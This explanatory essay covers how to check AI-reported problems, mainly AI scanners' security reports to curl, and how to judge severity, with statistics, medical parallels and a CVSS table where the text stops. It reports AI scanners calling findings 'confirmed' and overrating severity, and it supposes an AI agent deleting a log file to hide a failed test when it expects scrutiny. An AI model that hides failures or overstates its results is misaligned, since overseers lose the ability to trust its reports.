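# Checking that an AI-reported problem is real, and judging how much it matters

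## Why a problem can be proved real before anyone knows how much it matters

AI systems now look for problems such as security flaws in source code, signs of disease in medical images, errors in research papers, and unsafe behaviour in other AI systems. A finding is an AI system's report that a particular problem exists. Whoever decides whether to act on the finding needs to know if the problem is real and how much it matters. Evidence that the problem is real often comes early and with little effort, but evidence about how much it matters usually takes more work to gather and may still be incomplete when the decision has to be made.

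Findings also arrive faster than people can assess them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, according to Anthropic's tracking dashboard. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, the sorting of findings by whether they are real, how much they matter and what to do first. Anthropic named the human capacity to validate findings as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

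### Forty-five reports to the curl project

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In late October 2026 one of its maintainers enrolled the project in a free scanning service. Projects that join receive reports straight from the company's strongest models, with no human review in between, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed security vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. Each report came with a reproducer, a piece of code or input that triggers the problem, and many came with a proposed fix.

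The maintainers worked through all 45 findings in public over the following days. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers accepted five findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. They classed 36 as "just bugs", meaning that the code did something wrong but the security consequences were absent or too remote to count. Three were not bugs. The remaining finding had the issue backwards, and its recommended patch would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

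Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, and five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Some of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low severity rating and now dismisses more far-fetched cases. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports it received turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% in this batch. Nobody has worked out how much of that difference the stricter standard explains.

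Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in May. Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations, ran it over about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of review, the curl security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation for programmers, so the team counted them as false positives. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he was a little amused that an AI would call its own findings confirmed. He also notes that the report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives among them. The model was good at noticing that code misbehaved but much less good at telling which misbehaviour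 was a security matter.

curl is an unusual target, because people have tested and audited it so heavily that few serious flaws remain for a scanner to find. But a gap of the same kind, if a smaller one, appears across more than a thousand open-source projects that Anthropic scanned with Mythos Preview. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the outcome: 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Put differently, about three in ten of the real problems were less serious than the model had made them out to be.

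### Four questions about one finding

The curl maintainers had to determine whether each reported problem was real and how bad the consequences would be if it took effect. They also had to determine how many systems, people or situations it affected, how often, and what anyone should do about it.

The existence check establishes whether a reported problem is real. It goes fastest when the finding comes with a witness, which is something that shows the problem when a person runs or inspects it. Examples are curl's reproducers, a failing test, and a marked region on a radiology scan. A finding that turns out to be real is a true positive, whatever its importance, and by that definition the November batch held 41 true positives. Anthropic uses the term in much the same way. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by early November. That share includes bugs that someone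 had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely ever to fix, for example because the code is hard to reach. Anthropic therefore describes the count of true positives as only one proxy for impact.

A problem's impact combines its severity and its scope. Severity is how bad the consequences are if the problem takes effect. Scope is how many systems, people or situations it affects, and how often. A problem can be high in one and very low in the other. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine is severe even if it exists only in a configuration that three people use. A misspelt word on a bank's login page has enormous scope but almost no severity.

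The labels used in practice often blur this distinction. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defines four "severity" levels, and the lowest is for a problem that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger", for instance because the options or protocols involved are rare. Rarity is a matter of scope, so what curl calls severity is closer to impact. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* also defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact. Anthropic keeps up to three such ratings for a single finding: Claude's initial rating, the outside firm's and the maintainer's.

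The response is whatever people do about a finding, including waiting or doing nothing. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of curl's 41 real problems still had no fix.

Doctors have faced the same difficulty for much longer and have two useful terms for it. An incidental finding is an abnormality that turns up in a test done for another reason, such as a small lump on the adrenal gland in a scan ordered for kidney stones. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient, so an overdiagnosed tumour is a true positive. Stenberg describes something close to overdiagnosis in AI-reported bugs, which tend to be problems that no user ever ran into and are often less important for that reason.

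A non-expert overseer is someone who is responsible for acting on findings but lacks specialist knowledge of their subject. It might be a manager whose product contains curl, a journal editor with an automated report of statistical errors, or an official who has to decide whether an AI system may stay in use. The curl maintainers are experts, and a team of them still took several days to reach a first verdict on 45 reports that came with working reproducers. A manager with the same tarball could perhaps have run the reproducers and watched something go wrong 41 times, but could not have told the five from the 36 by what appeared on the screen. A manager who trusted the reports and applied every proposed patch would have added one new vulnerability to the product.

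### Why one witness is enough for existence

The two kinds of question differ partly in their logic. The statement "there is an input that makes this program read memory it should not" claims that at least one such input exists, so one example is enough to prove it. Nobody has to understand how the finder found the example, why the program fails on it, or what other inputs do. If the input causes the forbidden read, the statement is true, and no later discovery about other inputs can make it false.

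The claim "nothing worse than a crash can follow from this flaw" covers everything the flaw could lead to. It is true only if no input, configuration, combination with a second flaw or sufficiently patient attacker can produce something worse. One test that ends in a stolen password would refute the claim, but even a thousand tests that end in a crash would not prove it.

The point can be put more exactly. Let C be the set of all conditions in which the flaw could take effect, and let h(c) be the harm that results in condition c. The worst case is

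S = max h(c), over all c in C.

A test in one condition, c₁, shows a harm h(c₁), and S cannot be smaller than that. A second test either leaves this floor where it was or raises it. After n tests the tester knows that

max( h(c₁), …, h(cₙ) ) ≤ S,

and does not know how far above the floor S lies. Demonstrated harm therefore sets a lower bound on severity. To rate the flaw low is to assert an upper bound, S ≤ L for some small L, and that means h(c) ≤ L for every c in C, including all the conditions that nobody tried. For curl, C takes in more than 110 operating systems, 28 processor architectures and every program that has the library built in.

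The first demonstration of a problem can set a high lower bound on its severity. When Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, it also built a working attack that forged certificates, which would let a fake bank website look legitimate to visitors. That attack proved both that the flaw existed and that its consequences were serious.

Usually, a demonstration that a problem is real proves very little about its severity, for two reasons. First, the minimum harm it establishes may be close to zero. A reproducer that crashes curl proves that curl can crash, but whether the crash hurts anybody depends on what the surrounding program does next. Second, a demonstration shows what can happen under the conditions tested, but not how often those conditions arise. Someone may show real damage from a sequence of options that no actual application has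 ever used. That damage is a sound lower bound on severity, even though the problem may affect nobody. But a maintainer who dismisses the finding because nobody uses those options together is making a claim about all users, including those nobody has checked.

### What a low rating has to deny

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out the general form of this problem for computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), writing that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". Observing a bad outcome shows that a system does not always avoid them. If nobody has observed one, the system may always avoid them, or one may not have happened yet, and no observation can distinguish these cases. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that the password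 is secure, nor does it refute anyone who insists that somebody will guess it eventually.

Herley's argument is about whole systems and the measures that protect them, but it also applies to a single finding. Saying that nothing worse follows from a flaw amounts to claiming that the system, with the flaw in it, is secure against everything worse, and observation cannot establish that kind of claim.

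curl supplied an example in August 2026. On the 24th Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more problems and that OpenAI's Codex Security, another AI scanner, showed an empty list. A security company called AISLE then ran its own system on the same code and sent 29 reports, and within days of the empty results six of its findings had become official vulnerability records. The account comes from the company itself, in Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, and it is an advertisement as well as a report. The sequence of events rests on Stenberg's dated public posts, though. Two capable searchers had come back with nothing, and there was something there.

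It is sometimes possible to prove that no exploit exists. Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives a small example. His program stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number, and returns a secret to anyone who supplies the matching password. The security property is that an attacker should do no better than guessing, so the chance of extracting a given secret over n interactions should be at most n/2³². Dullien writes one version that keeps the pairs in a plain array and another that keeps them in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. He then lets the attacker flip any one bit of the machine's memory, once. He proves that this doesn't help the attacker against the array version, though it is enough to break the security property in the linked-list version.

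The fault is the same flipped bit in both versions, but its severity is total in one and zero in the other. Establishing this required analysing the whole program, not just the fault, and the program was a toy designed to make that analysis possible. Dullien thinks that when ordinary software has memory corruption, an attacker with enough time to prepare will usually find a way to exploit it, so unexploitable flaws are the exception. This seems to conflict with a project treating four in five reports as just bugs, but the two are compatible if most of those reports concern something other than memory corruption. The Mythos scan in May found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, but Stenberg does not break down the November batch by type.

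Proof is also limited, because it applies to a model of the system. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, a 2024 paper on the foundations of the field, accepts that only provable security offers a formal guarantee, and that this guarantee may not hold for the software as people actually run it. The paper proposes treating each successful attack as a counterexample that improves the model, so that the model gets closer to the real system over time. Herley makes a related point about the assumptions that proofs make about what an attacker can and cannot do. If a proof wrongly assumes that an attacker cannot do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake, but nothing will ever expose the mistake of assuming that an attacker can do something they can't.

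In practice, then, nearly every low rating is based on competent people having looked for a worse outcome and not found one. This is weaker than proof, but it is still evidence, and it gets stronger the harder they looked and the better they knew the code. For curl, which has had years of automated testing and paid audits, it can be quite strong. But an outsider has difficulty judging how strong it is, because the thoroughness of a search depends on which attacks the searcher thought of, and a non-expert overseer has no list of possible attacks to compare against.

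None of this makes high ratings more trustworthy in general. Some are backed by a working attack, but others rest only on the words "could lead to". Those can't be refuted, as Herley describes, because no observation can show that the feared outcome will never happen. An overseer who treats every unrefuted possibility as a reason for alarm will therefore be alarmed all the time. The difficulty of refuting such claims also pushes raters, human or machine, toward high scores, because a high score needs only one plausible path to disaster, while a low score is what *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) calls "a claim of absence".

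Even a perfect account of what the flaw does would leave much of its severity undecided, because severity depends on facts outside the flaw. The curl team considers how an attacker would reach the code, what privileges the attack requires, which build options and platforms it needs, and what the attacker could then read, change or disable. Most of these depend on conditions that the reproducer did not include. For example, the malicious server might sit behind a company's firewall, or the application might restart itself after a crash or control an infusion pump. A person judges such possibilities by starting from the reproducer and reasoning about cases that have not occurred, using knowledge of how people deploy the software.

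Choosing a response also requires a view about what is worth protecting and how much effort it deserves, which such knowledge can't supply. Under curl's policy, the team closes reports of low or medium severity without action if they affect only releases more than three years old, because it has no capacity for what it calls "lost causes". A hospital whose equipment contains a four-year-old release might accept every fact in such a report, agree with the rating, and still want a fix. It would be disagreeing with the maintainers about whether they should spend their time reducing the hospital's risk. Stenberg faced a similar choice about the scanner itself. Its findings helped improve curl, but they were so trivial that he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if this continued.

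Responding to every real finding as though it might be grave also has a drawback, because each scan would add safeguards that are hard to remove. Herley shows that new information can justify adding a protective measure but never removing one, since nobody can demonstrate that a system would have been fine without it. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes how safeguards therefore accumulate in organisations over the years, including ones that are no longer useful, because anyone who proposes removing one faces an objection they cannot disprove.

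### Where the asymmetry weakens

The argument so far assumes that a reported problem is the kind of thing one example can show. Plenty of reported problems are not.

Suppose an AI auditor reports that a hiring model favours men over equally qualified women. No single rejected application can prove this, because a fair model rejects people too. The problem exists only as a difference between acceptance rates. If the model accepts 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 comparable women, the gap is ten percentage points. The standard error of that gap, which is how much it typically varies by chance, is nearly seven points, so the finding might well be noise. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the standard error falls to about two points, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. Checking that the problem is real therefore requires a sample, a fair comparison group and a decision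 about how much doubt to tolerate, and a non-expert cannot do it just by running the model and watching the results.

The size of the gap is easier to establish, though, because the calculation that shows the gap is real also measures it. The estimate of ten points, give or take about four, provides both an upper and a lower bound. Statistics can also bound the rate of a failure that has never been observed. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This is consistent with Herley's result, which concerns predictions with no time limit, because observation can refute a claim about a stated rate over a stated period. But the trials have to resemble real use. An attacker looks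 for the one input in a million that works rather than sampling inputs at random, so a low average failure rate is little evidence of safety against attack.

Claims about intent can reverse the usual order, because the damage may be known while the reported problem remains unproved. Suppose a monitoring system reports that an AI agent deleted a log file to hide a failed test. The missing file is good evidence of the deletion, but not of the motive. To establish the motive, someone has to rule out the innocent explanations, such as a routine clean-up, a misread instruction or a bug in the file handling, and there is no complete list of these. Similarly, an overseer may know that the same image appears twice in a research paper, and that the paper's main result has lost its support, without knowing whether the cause was fraud or a mix-up of files. A claim about intent resembles a low severity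 rating in that it denies a whole class of alternatives, so further evidence makes it more or less probable without settling it. Repeating the situation with variations helps where it is possible, as it often is with an AI agent. If the agent deletes logs only after failed tests, and only when it has reason to think someone will read them, the innocent explanations become hard to sustain.

The curl figures best illustrate the case of disputed definitions. Dullien observes that a flaw can be defined only by reference to what the flawless version of the program would have been, and that not every malfunction has security implications. Someone therefore has to specify the intended behaviour and the security properties. Most real software has no complete specification, so projects decide what counts as they go, and curl has written its decisions down. Its policy says "A vulnerability is a bug"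 and then lists kinds of bug that normally do not qualify as vulnerabilities. If a malicious server can crash curl, "and nothing worse", that is probably not a vulnerability, because the server could cause as much trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, and because applications ought to survive ordinary crashes. Small memory leaks do not count either, though a large leak might, and curl acknowledges in the policy that people can argue about which is which. Failures that occur only when a programmer uses the library in ways its documentation rules out usually do not count. The three false positives in the May report were similar to this last kind, because they described real behaviour that curl had documented.

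These exclusions are mostly judgements about consequences. curl classes a bug as a vulnerability when it can do enough harm to enough people and ordinary precautions don't already cover that harm. Deciding whether a vulnerability exists therefore includes judging its severity, which is why one batch of reports could be 91% right when counting real problems and 11% right when counting vulnerabilities. Headline accuracy rates for AI scanners mean little without knowing what the assessors counted. The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard comes from security firms that reviewed findings across many projects, and it includes real bugs that maintainers will not fix. The 11% comes from the maintainers of one heavily audited project that had just tightened its standard. When curl's results are also counted by whether a real problem was present, the figure is within a few points of Anthropic's.

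There is less to dispute if the finding describes behaviour without labelling it. A witness can settle the claim "This response from a server makes curl crash" for experts and non-experts alike. Whether the crash counts as a vulnerability depends on a threshold set by curl's maintainers, who moved it in the same autumn that the 45 reports arrived.

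## Confirming that the reported problem is real

When a finding describes behaviour, the existence check has six steps. The overseer restates the claim so that it can be shown to be false, obtains a witness, and runs or inspects that witness independently. The overseer then checks that the witness shows the claimed problem rather than a different one, compares the behaviour with the documentation, and looks for earlier reports of the problem. Experienced maintainers often take these steps out of order, but non-experts do better to follow the order because each step produces something the next one needs. For instance, it is hard to search for duplicates before knowing what the problem is.

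One example is a flaw that curl's maintainers fixed in June 2026. Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores with a visitor's software and gets back on later visits. A site must not set a cookie for a whole shared domain such as co.uk, because the cookie would work across unrelated sites. Stenberg explains that curl normally refused such a cookie, but if the address ended in a dot ("example.co.uk."), the check missed the cookie and curl stored it.

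### Restating the claim

If the finding had been reported as "improper domain validation in the cookie engine may enable cross-site attacks", no observation could contradict it. A test could disprove the claim that "curl 8.20.0 stores a cookie for co.uk when the address ends in a dot, and refuses it when the dot is missing" within a minute. This wording includes the version, the affected part, the trigger, and both the expected and the observed behaviour. A non-expert can usually copy these details from the report and ask whoever submitted the finding for any that are missing.

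A report fails this step when it depends on an "if" or a "could" that nobody can replace with a fact. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports in open-source software, gives an example from Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser. A security scanner built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced ten findings about the tool, including one that described how an attacker could make it fetch data from an address of the attacker's choosing. The scenario was labelled "Validated", but its first condition was that the attacker controlled a particular web address in the code. A project member replied that the address was a fixed constant pointing to GitHub. Someone who didn't understand the attack could still have learned this by asking one question about that condition.

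### Getting a witness and running it

The witness should come with the finding, because otherwise the recipient has to build it. For the cookie flaw, it would be a small test server that tries to set the forbidden cookie, plus the commands that make curl visit it. Building a witness used to be one of the harder parts of a reporter's work, but Stenberg says "now it's just a prompt or two". A non-expert can therefore reasonably insist on one. Even so, about 19% of the reports that Liu and colleagues classed as AI discoveries did not give adequate steps for reproducing the problem.

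Sometimes reading the evidence is enough to confirm a problem. In March 2026 someone reported a mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in code for a processor design called RISC-V. According to a comment in the code, a function should return an error if either of two inputs was missing, but the code below it went ahead if either input was present. The reporter had found the mistake with Claude and said they were not a RISC-V expert, but the contradiction was visible from reading the comment and the code together. A maintainer confirmed the mistake, which came from copying another file.

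If the witness is a program, someone other than the finder should run it. That person should get the version named in the claim from the project's own site and use a separate or virtual machine, because the reproducer is a stranger's code. Output pasted into the report doesn't count as a run. In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg describes AI-made reports in which the function supposedly at fault did not exist and the output was wrong. Having a second AI agent merely read the report is not much of a safeguard. The ten Browser-use findings remained after a "multi-agent review" had rejected 23.1% as false positives.

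How much skill the run takes depends mostly on how the finder packaged the witness. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious memory flaw in curl and supplied a Docker image, a bundle containing a program and the system it needs to run. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. To run a package like that, a non-expert needs to install one tool and type the given commands, or have a colleague who can. If the finder supplies loose source files without instructions, a non-expert may be unable to interpret even the first error message.

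An attempt to reproduce a reported problem can fail with an error about a missing function, or the program can run normally. A missing function suggests that the AI invented it, though testing the wrong version can cause the same error. A normal run is ambiguous, because the problem may depend on an operating system or a setting that the tester doesn't have. Liu's team had one of its reports rejected because the failure appeared only with sanitizers on, which are testing tools that stop a program at memory errors that might not otherwise crash it. The sensible response is to ask for the exact environment and try again. If the problem still does not appear, the finding is unreproduced, but it has not been shown to be false.

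### Checking that it shows the claimed problem

A program can crash for reasons unrelated to the finding. One reporter claimed that an oversized cookie caused an overflow in curl, and attached a proof of concept. The attached code never called curl's library, so it could not show a bug in curl. The reporter withdrew the claim after the maintainers pointed this out.

A non-expert's best protection is a control run, in which only the supposed cause changes. In the cookie example, the tester removes the dot and repeats the visit. If curl now refuses the cookie, the dot made the difference. If curl still stores it, the cause is something else, perhaps a copy of curl built without the domain check. The tester can also run the same witness on version 8.21.0, which contains the fix, and compare the results. For a crash, the error output normally includes a stack trace, which lists the functions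 that were active when the program stopped. If the trace contains only functions from the reproducer and none from the suspected software, that is evidence against the report, and anyone can check for it by comparing names.

Control runs can miss a reproducer that calls the right library in a way no correct program would, for instance by releasing a piece of memory and then handing it back to the library. The crash is real and happens inside the library, but the reproducer is at fault. Before submitting their own findings, Liu and colleagues had reviewers examine the rules for using each function, the order of the calls, and which part of the program was responsible for each piece of memory. A non-expert can't do that and should ask a programmer who knows the library.

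It also helps to check the reported behaviour separately from the explanation for it. Even in reports that maintainers accepted as valid, they rejected or corrected about 33% of the technical claims and 34% of the proposed fixes. Confirming that the cookie gets through does not confirm the reporter's explanation of why it does, and a patch based on a wrong explanation may not fix the problem.

### Documented behaviour and duplicates

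The overseer next compares what the software did with what its makers said it would do. An AI system can help find the relevant passage in the documentation, as long as the overseer then reads it directly. The finding is invalid if the documentation describes the behaviour as intended or warns against what the reproducer does. In the study by Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described expected behaviour, and 23% concerned something outside the project's responsibility, such as an unsupported version. If the documentation doesn't cover the behaviour, the maintainers have to say what they intended, because an outsider can't establish that by testing.

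The last step is to search for duplicates in the project's issue tracker and in public vulnerability records. The affected function and the trigger make better search terms than the report's title, since two AI systems may describe the same bug in quite different words. Running the witness against the newest version of the code can also reveal a known problem, however it was described. If the witness no longer works, someone has probably already fixed the problem.

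Even organisations with good records get this step wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three totals on its vulnerability dashboard, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because many of those findings turned out to duplicate its other findings. A duplicate is still a real problem, so the overseer should not count it as an error by the finder, but can stop investigating it and follow the earlier report.

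### What 120,918 bug reports show

The advice to demand a witness has some statistical support. Liu and colleagues collected 120,918 bug reports that people opened between January 2024 and September 2026 in the Linux kernel and 100 other projects, drawn at random from 376 popular repositories. They identified 3,000 reports as involving AI. In 2,508 of these, a person had run into the problem and used AI to investigate or describe it, and in 396, AI had discovered the problem. In the other 96, maintainers suspected AI involvement, but it was not confirmed. The share of all reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

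The researchers judged validity by the maintainers' verdicts. A language model read each discussion and recorded whether the maintainers had accepted the bug, rejected it or left it undecided. A second model repeated the work, and three people resolved the disagreements. This is a reasonable way to process half a million comments, though errors that both models made could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also counted reports as AI-involved only if reporters mentioned AI or maintainers suspected it, so the comparison group must contain some undetected AI use.

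The team used the 68,773 reports with a definite verdict to estimate how validity varied with the way reporters had used AI, controlling for project, quarter and the role AI had played. The results are odds ratios. If p is the probability that a report is valid, its odds of being valid are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio of 2 means those odds double.

| Use of AI | Odds ratio for validity | 95% confidence interval |
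|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 |
| Problem diagnosis | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 |
| Report writing | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 |

For a report that would otherwise have an even chance of being valid, an odds ratio of 2.25 corresponds to a chance of about 69%, and 1.42 to about 59%. Help with the writing makes no detectable difference. These are associations, and the one for reproduction probably partly reflects reverse causation, since an AI system is more likely to reproduce a bug if the bug exists. Reproduction is still informative for someone deciding whether to believe a finding, because it is hard to produce a witness for a problem that doesn't exist.

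The study's result on writing matters especially to non-experts, who are the readers most likely to judge a report by how thorough it looks. Half of the AI-involved reports were complete enough to investigate without major assumptions, compared with a third of the others. But within the same project and quarter, maintainers confirmed the two groups at practically the same rate. Completeness is still associated with validity, as highly complete reports, with or without AI involvement, had 1.59 times the odds of being valid that moderately complete ones had. However, readers can no longer take a long, well-organised report as a sign that a careful person is responsible for it.

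AI-made reproducers need checking too. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that reporters had openly attributed to AI (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of other reproducers. With such a small sample, the true rejection rate for the AI-made ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. This result fits the cookie overflow case, where a proof of concept meant very little until someone looked at what it did.

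Maintainers had confirmed about 26% of the AI-discovered reports and rejected 12%, while the remaining 62% had no clear verdict. They replied to fewer than a fifth of these reports within 30 days. An overseer can infer very little from seeing that such a report is closed in a public tracker. Of 160 that closed within 90 days, 96 had no verdict, and 71 of those had no comments either.

The team then tried its own advice on 53 AI-discovered bugs. Each report named the version tested and included a reproducer cut down to the smallest input that triggered the bug, which the submitter had rerun on the latest code. A named person answered questions afterwards. Maintainers confirmed 37 bugs, rejected two and had not yet decided on the other 14. The confirmation rate was 70%, compared with 26% for AI-discovered bugs in the main dataset, but the difference can't be attributed entirely to the procedure.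 All 53 bugs came from fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs until something breaks, so each bug was found with an input that triggered it. Only 4% of the AI-discovered bugs in the main dataset came from fuzzing. Half came from AI systems reading source code, which can suggest a bug but doesn't demonstrate it.

### How fabricated reports to curl declined

Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes early cases, from 2023, of false security reports made to the curl project with AI help. In one, a user relying on Google's Bard falsely reported that details of an unreleased security fix had leaked onto the internet. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the project had still not seen a single valid security report made with AI help. By July, according to his *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of the year's submissions were what he called AI slop, and only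 about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

Refuting each of these reports took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work in total. Some of those members had about three hours a week to give to curl. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (bagder, 2025), a public list by Stenberg under his GitHub username, had reached 36 entries by November 2025, with titles such as "Buffer overflow in strcpy" that would alarm anyone who couldn't check them.

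The curl project tried several deterrents. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that a compulsory question about AI use worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could come back under new names. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

When the project reopened its old reporting channel in March, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, at or above the 2024 level, and many more of the other reports described ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Reports had improved even though AI by then had a part in nearly every submission. In October, Stenberg wrote that slop had been "practically gone" since the spring. The workload still kept growing. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the better reports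 took longer to deal with because they led to patches and advisories (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

Better models arrived at almost the same time as curl ended its payments, so curl's experience alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Two other pieces of evidence favour the models as the explanation. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had noticed the same trend. Across the 101 projects that Liu and colleagues studied, the share judged valid among AI-involved reports with a verdict rose by nearly five percentage points per quarter. The share without a verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so some of the apparent improvement may come from doubtful reports that nobody has rejected yet.

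The change has altered the kind of false finding a non-expert is likely to see. In 2025, many false findings had no working witness, so trying to run one would have exposed them. The false findings that remain tend to involve real behaviour that the documentation allows or that someone has already reported, and only the later steps reveal these.

### What a "true positive rate" counts

Overseers who can't check every finding will want to know how often a given finder is right. The most detailed public figure is the true positive rate on the dashboard that Anthropic updated on 2 November 2026. In medicine and statistics that phrase normally means sensitivity, the share of existing problems that a test detects. Anthropic uses it for the share of reviewed findings that proved real, which statisticians call precision:

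precision = real findings / all findings reviewed = 6,009 / 6,376 = 94.2%.

Precision carries no information about the problems that the models missed.

The figure comes from six outside security firms, which reproduce each issue and decide whether it is a real bug. Duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will probably not fix count as real, so the figure is a poor guide to how many new, useful fixes a scan will produce. Of the 5,087 findings that had reached maintainers, 629 had a released patch. Anthropic considers the number of released patches a more reliable indicator of impact, but a slow one. The figure also leaves out most of what maintainers receive, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings directly, with no outside review. Maintainers have to check for themselves whether those are real.

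The larger uncertainty is about the findings that no firm has looked at. The reviewed findings make up only about 17% of the 37,966 candidates. If u is the share of real problems among the other 31,590, the share among all candidates is

(6,009 + 31,590u) / 37,966.

This is 16% if u = 0 and 99% if u = 1. The reviewed findings narrow that range only to the extent that they resemble the unreviewed ones.

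The reviewed findings were not a random sample. According to counts Anthropic published in May 2026, the models had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, but those made up roughly nine in ten of the findings that had been reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Echo, a software supply-chain security company, concluded that the precision figure might describe only the best candidates. If the most convincing findings were reviewed first, u could be well below 94%.

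Some evidence suggests that the bias is modest. If reviewers had started with the most convincing candidates and worked downwards, precision should have fallen as they went. But it was 90.8% for the first 1,900 findings, up to May, and the later totals imply that it rose to about 96% for the next 4,476. In the curl batch, where no person had picked out the promising reports, 41 of 45 findings were real. However, newer models contributed to the later findings and may have raised their quality, and curl is only one project. With little work compared to what they have already done, reviewers could estimate u directly, to within about five percentage points, by checking 400 candidates drawn at random from the unreviewed pile.

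### When the witness is a piece of tissue

Medical findings get the same kind of check, but with poorer tools. An AI system may mark a region of a scan as a possible tumour, and a second reader, usually another radiologist, can then examine the same image. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read every mammogram independently and send disagreements to a third reader or a panel. This catches oversights and misinterpretations, but it cannot help when the image itself is misleading, because a harmless scar that resembles a tumour will do so for both readers. A different type of scan, or a repeat after some months to see whether the spot has grown, adds information missing from the first image.

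A biopsy is the deciding test for many suspected cancers. A doctor removes a small piece of suspicious tissue with a needle or in an operation, and a pathologist examines the cells under a microscope. Finding malignant cells confirms the cancer, just as finding one input that crashes a program confirms a bug. Finding none proves less, because the needle may have missed the cancer.

The curl tester could repeat the cookie visit as often as necessary, without expense or harm to anyone, and could remove the dot to see what changed. A biopsy causes pain and some risk of bleeding or infection, and a needle in the lung can make part of it collapse. A second pathologist can study the same slide, but getting fresh tissue requires another procedure, and doctors can't repeat the test on the same patient without the tumour to compare the results. A non-expert also needs a pathologist to interpret the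 result. Software maintainers can therefore ask for a witness before considering how much a finding matters, but doctors often have to estimate how dangerous an abnormality is likely to be before they can decide whether a biopsy is justified.

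## Rating the severity of a software flaw

The people responsible for a piece of software usually rate the severity of a confirmed flaw, and the rating affects how it is handled. Since 26 October 2026, for example, curl has asked people to report low and medium severity flaws in public, and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg explains that its maintainers choose among these four levels by following basic guidelines and looking at how they rated recent flaws. Many other organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10.

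### Eight judgements and a formula

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Version 3.1 has eight "base metrics". Four describe how hard the attack is and three describe the damage. The eighth, Scope, records whether the damage reaches components beyond the security boundary of the flawed one. It has nothing to do with scope in the sense of how many systems a problem affects. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* assigns a weight to each possible answer:

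| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if Scope is changed) |
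| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
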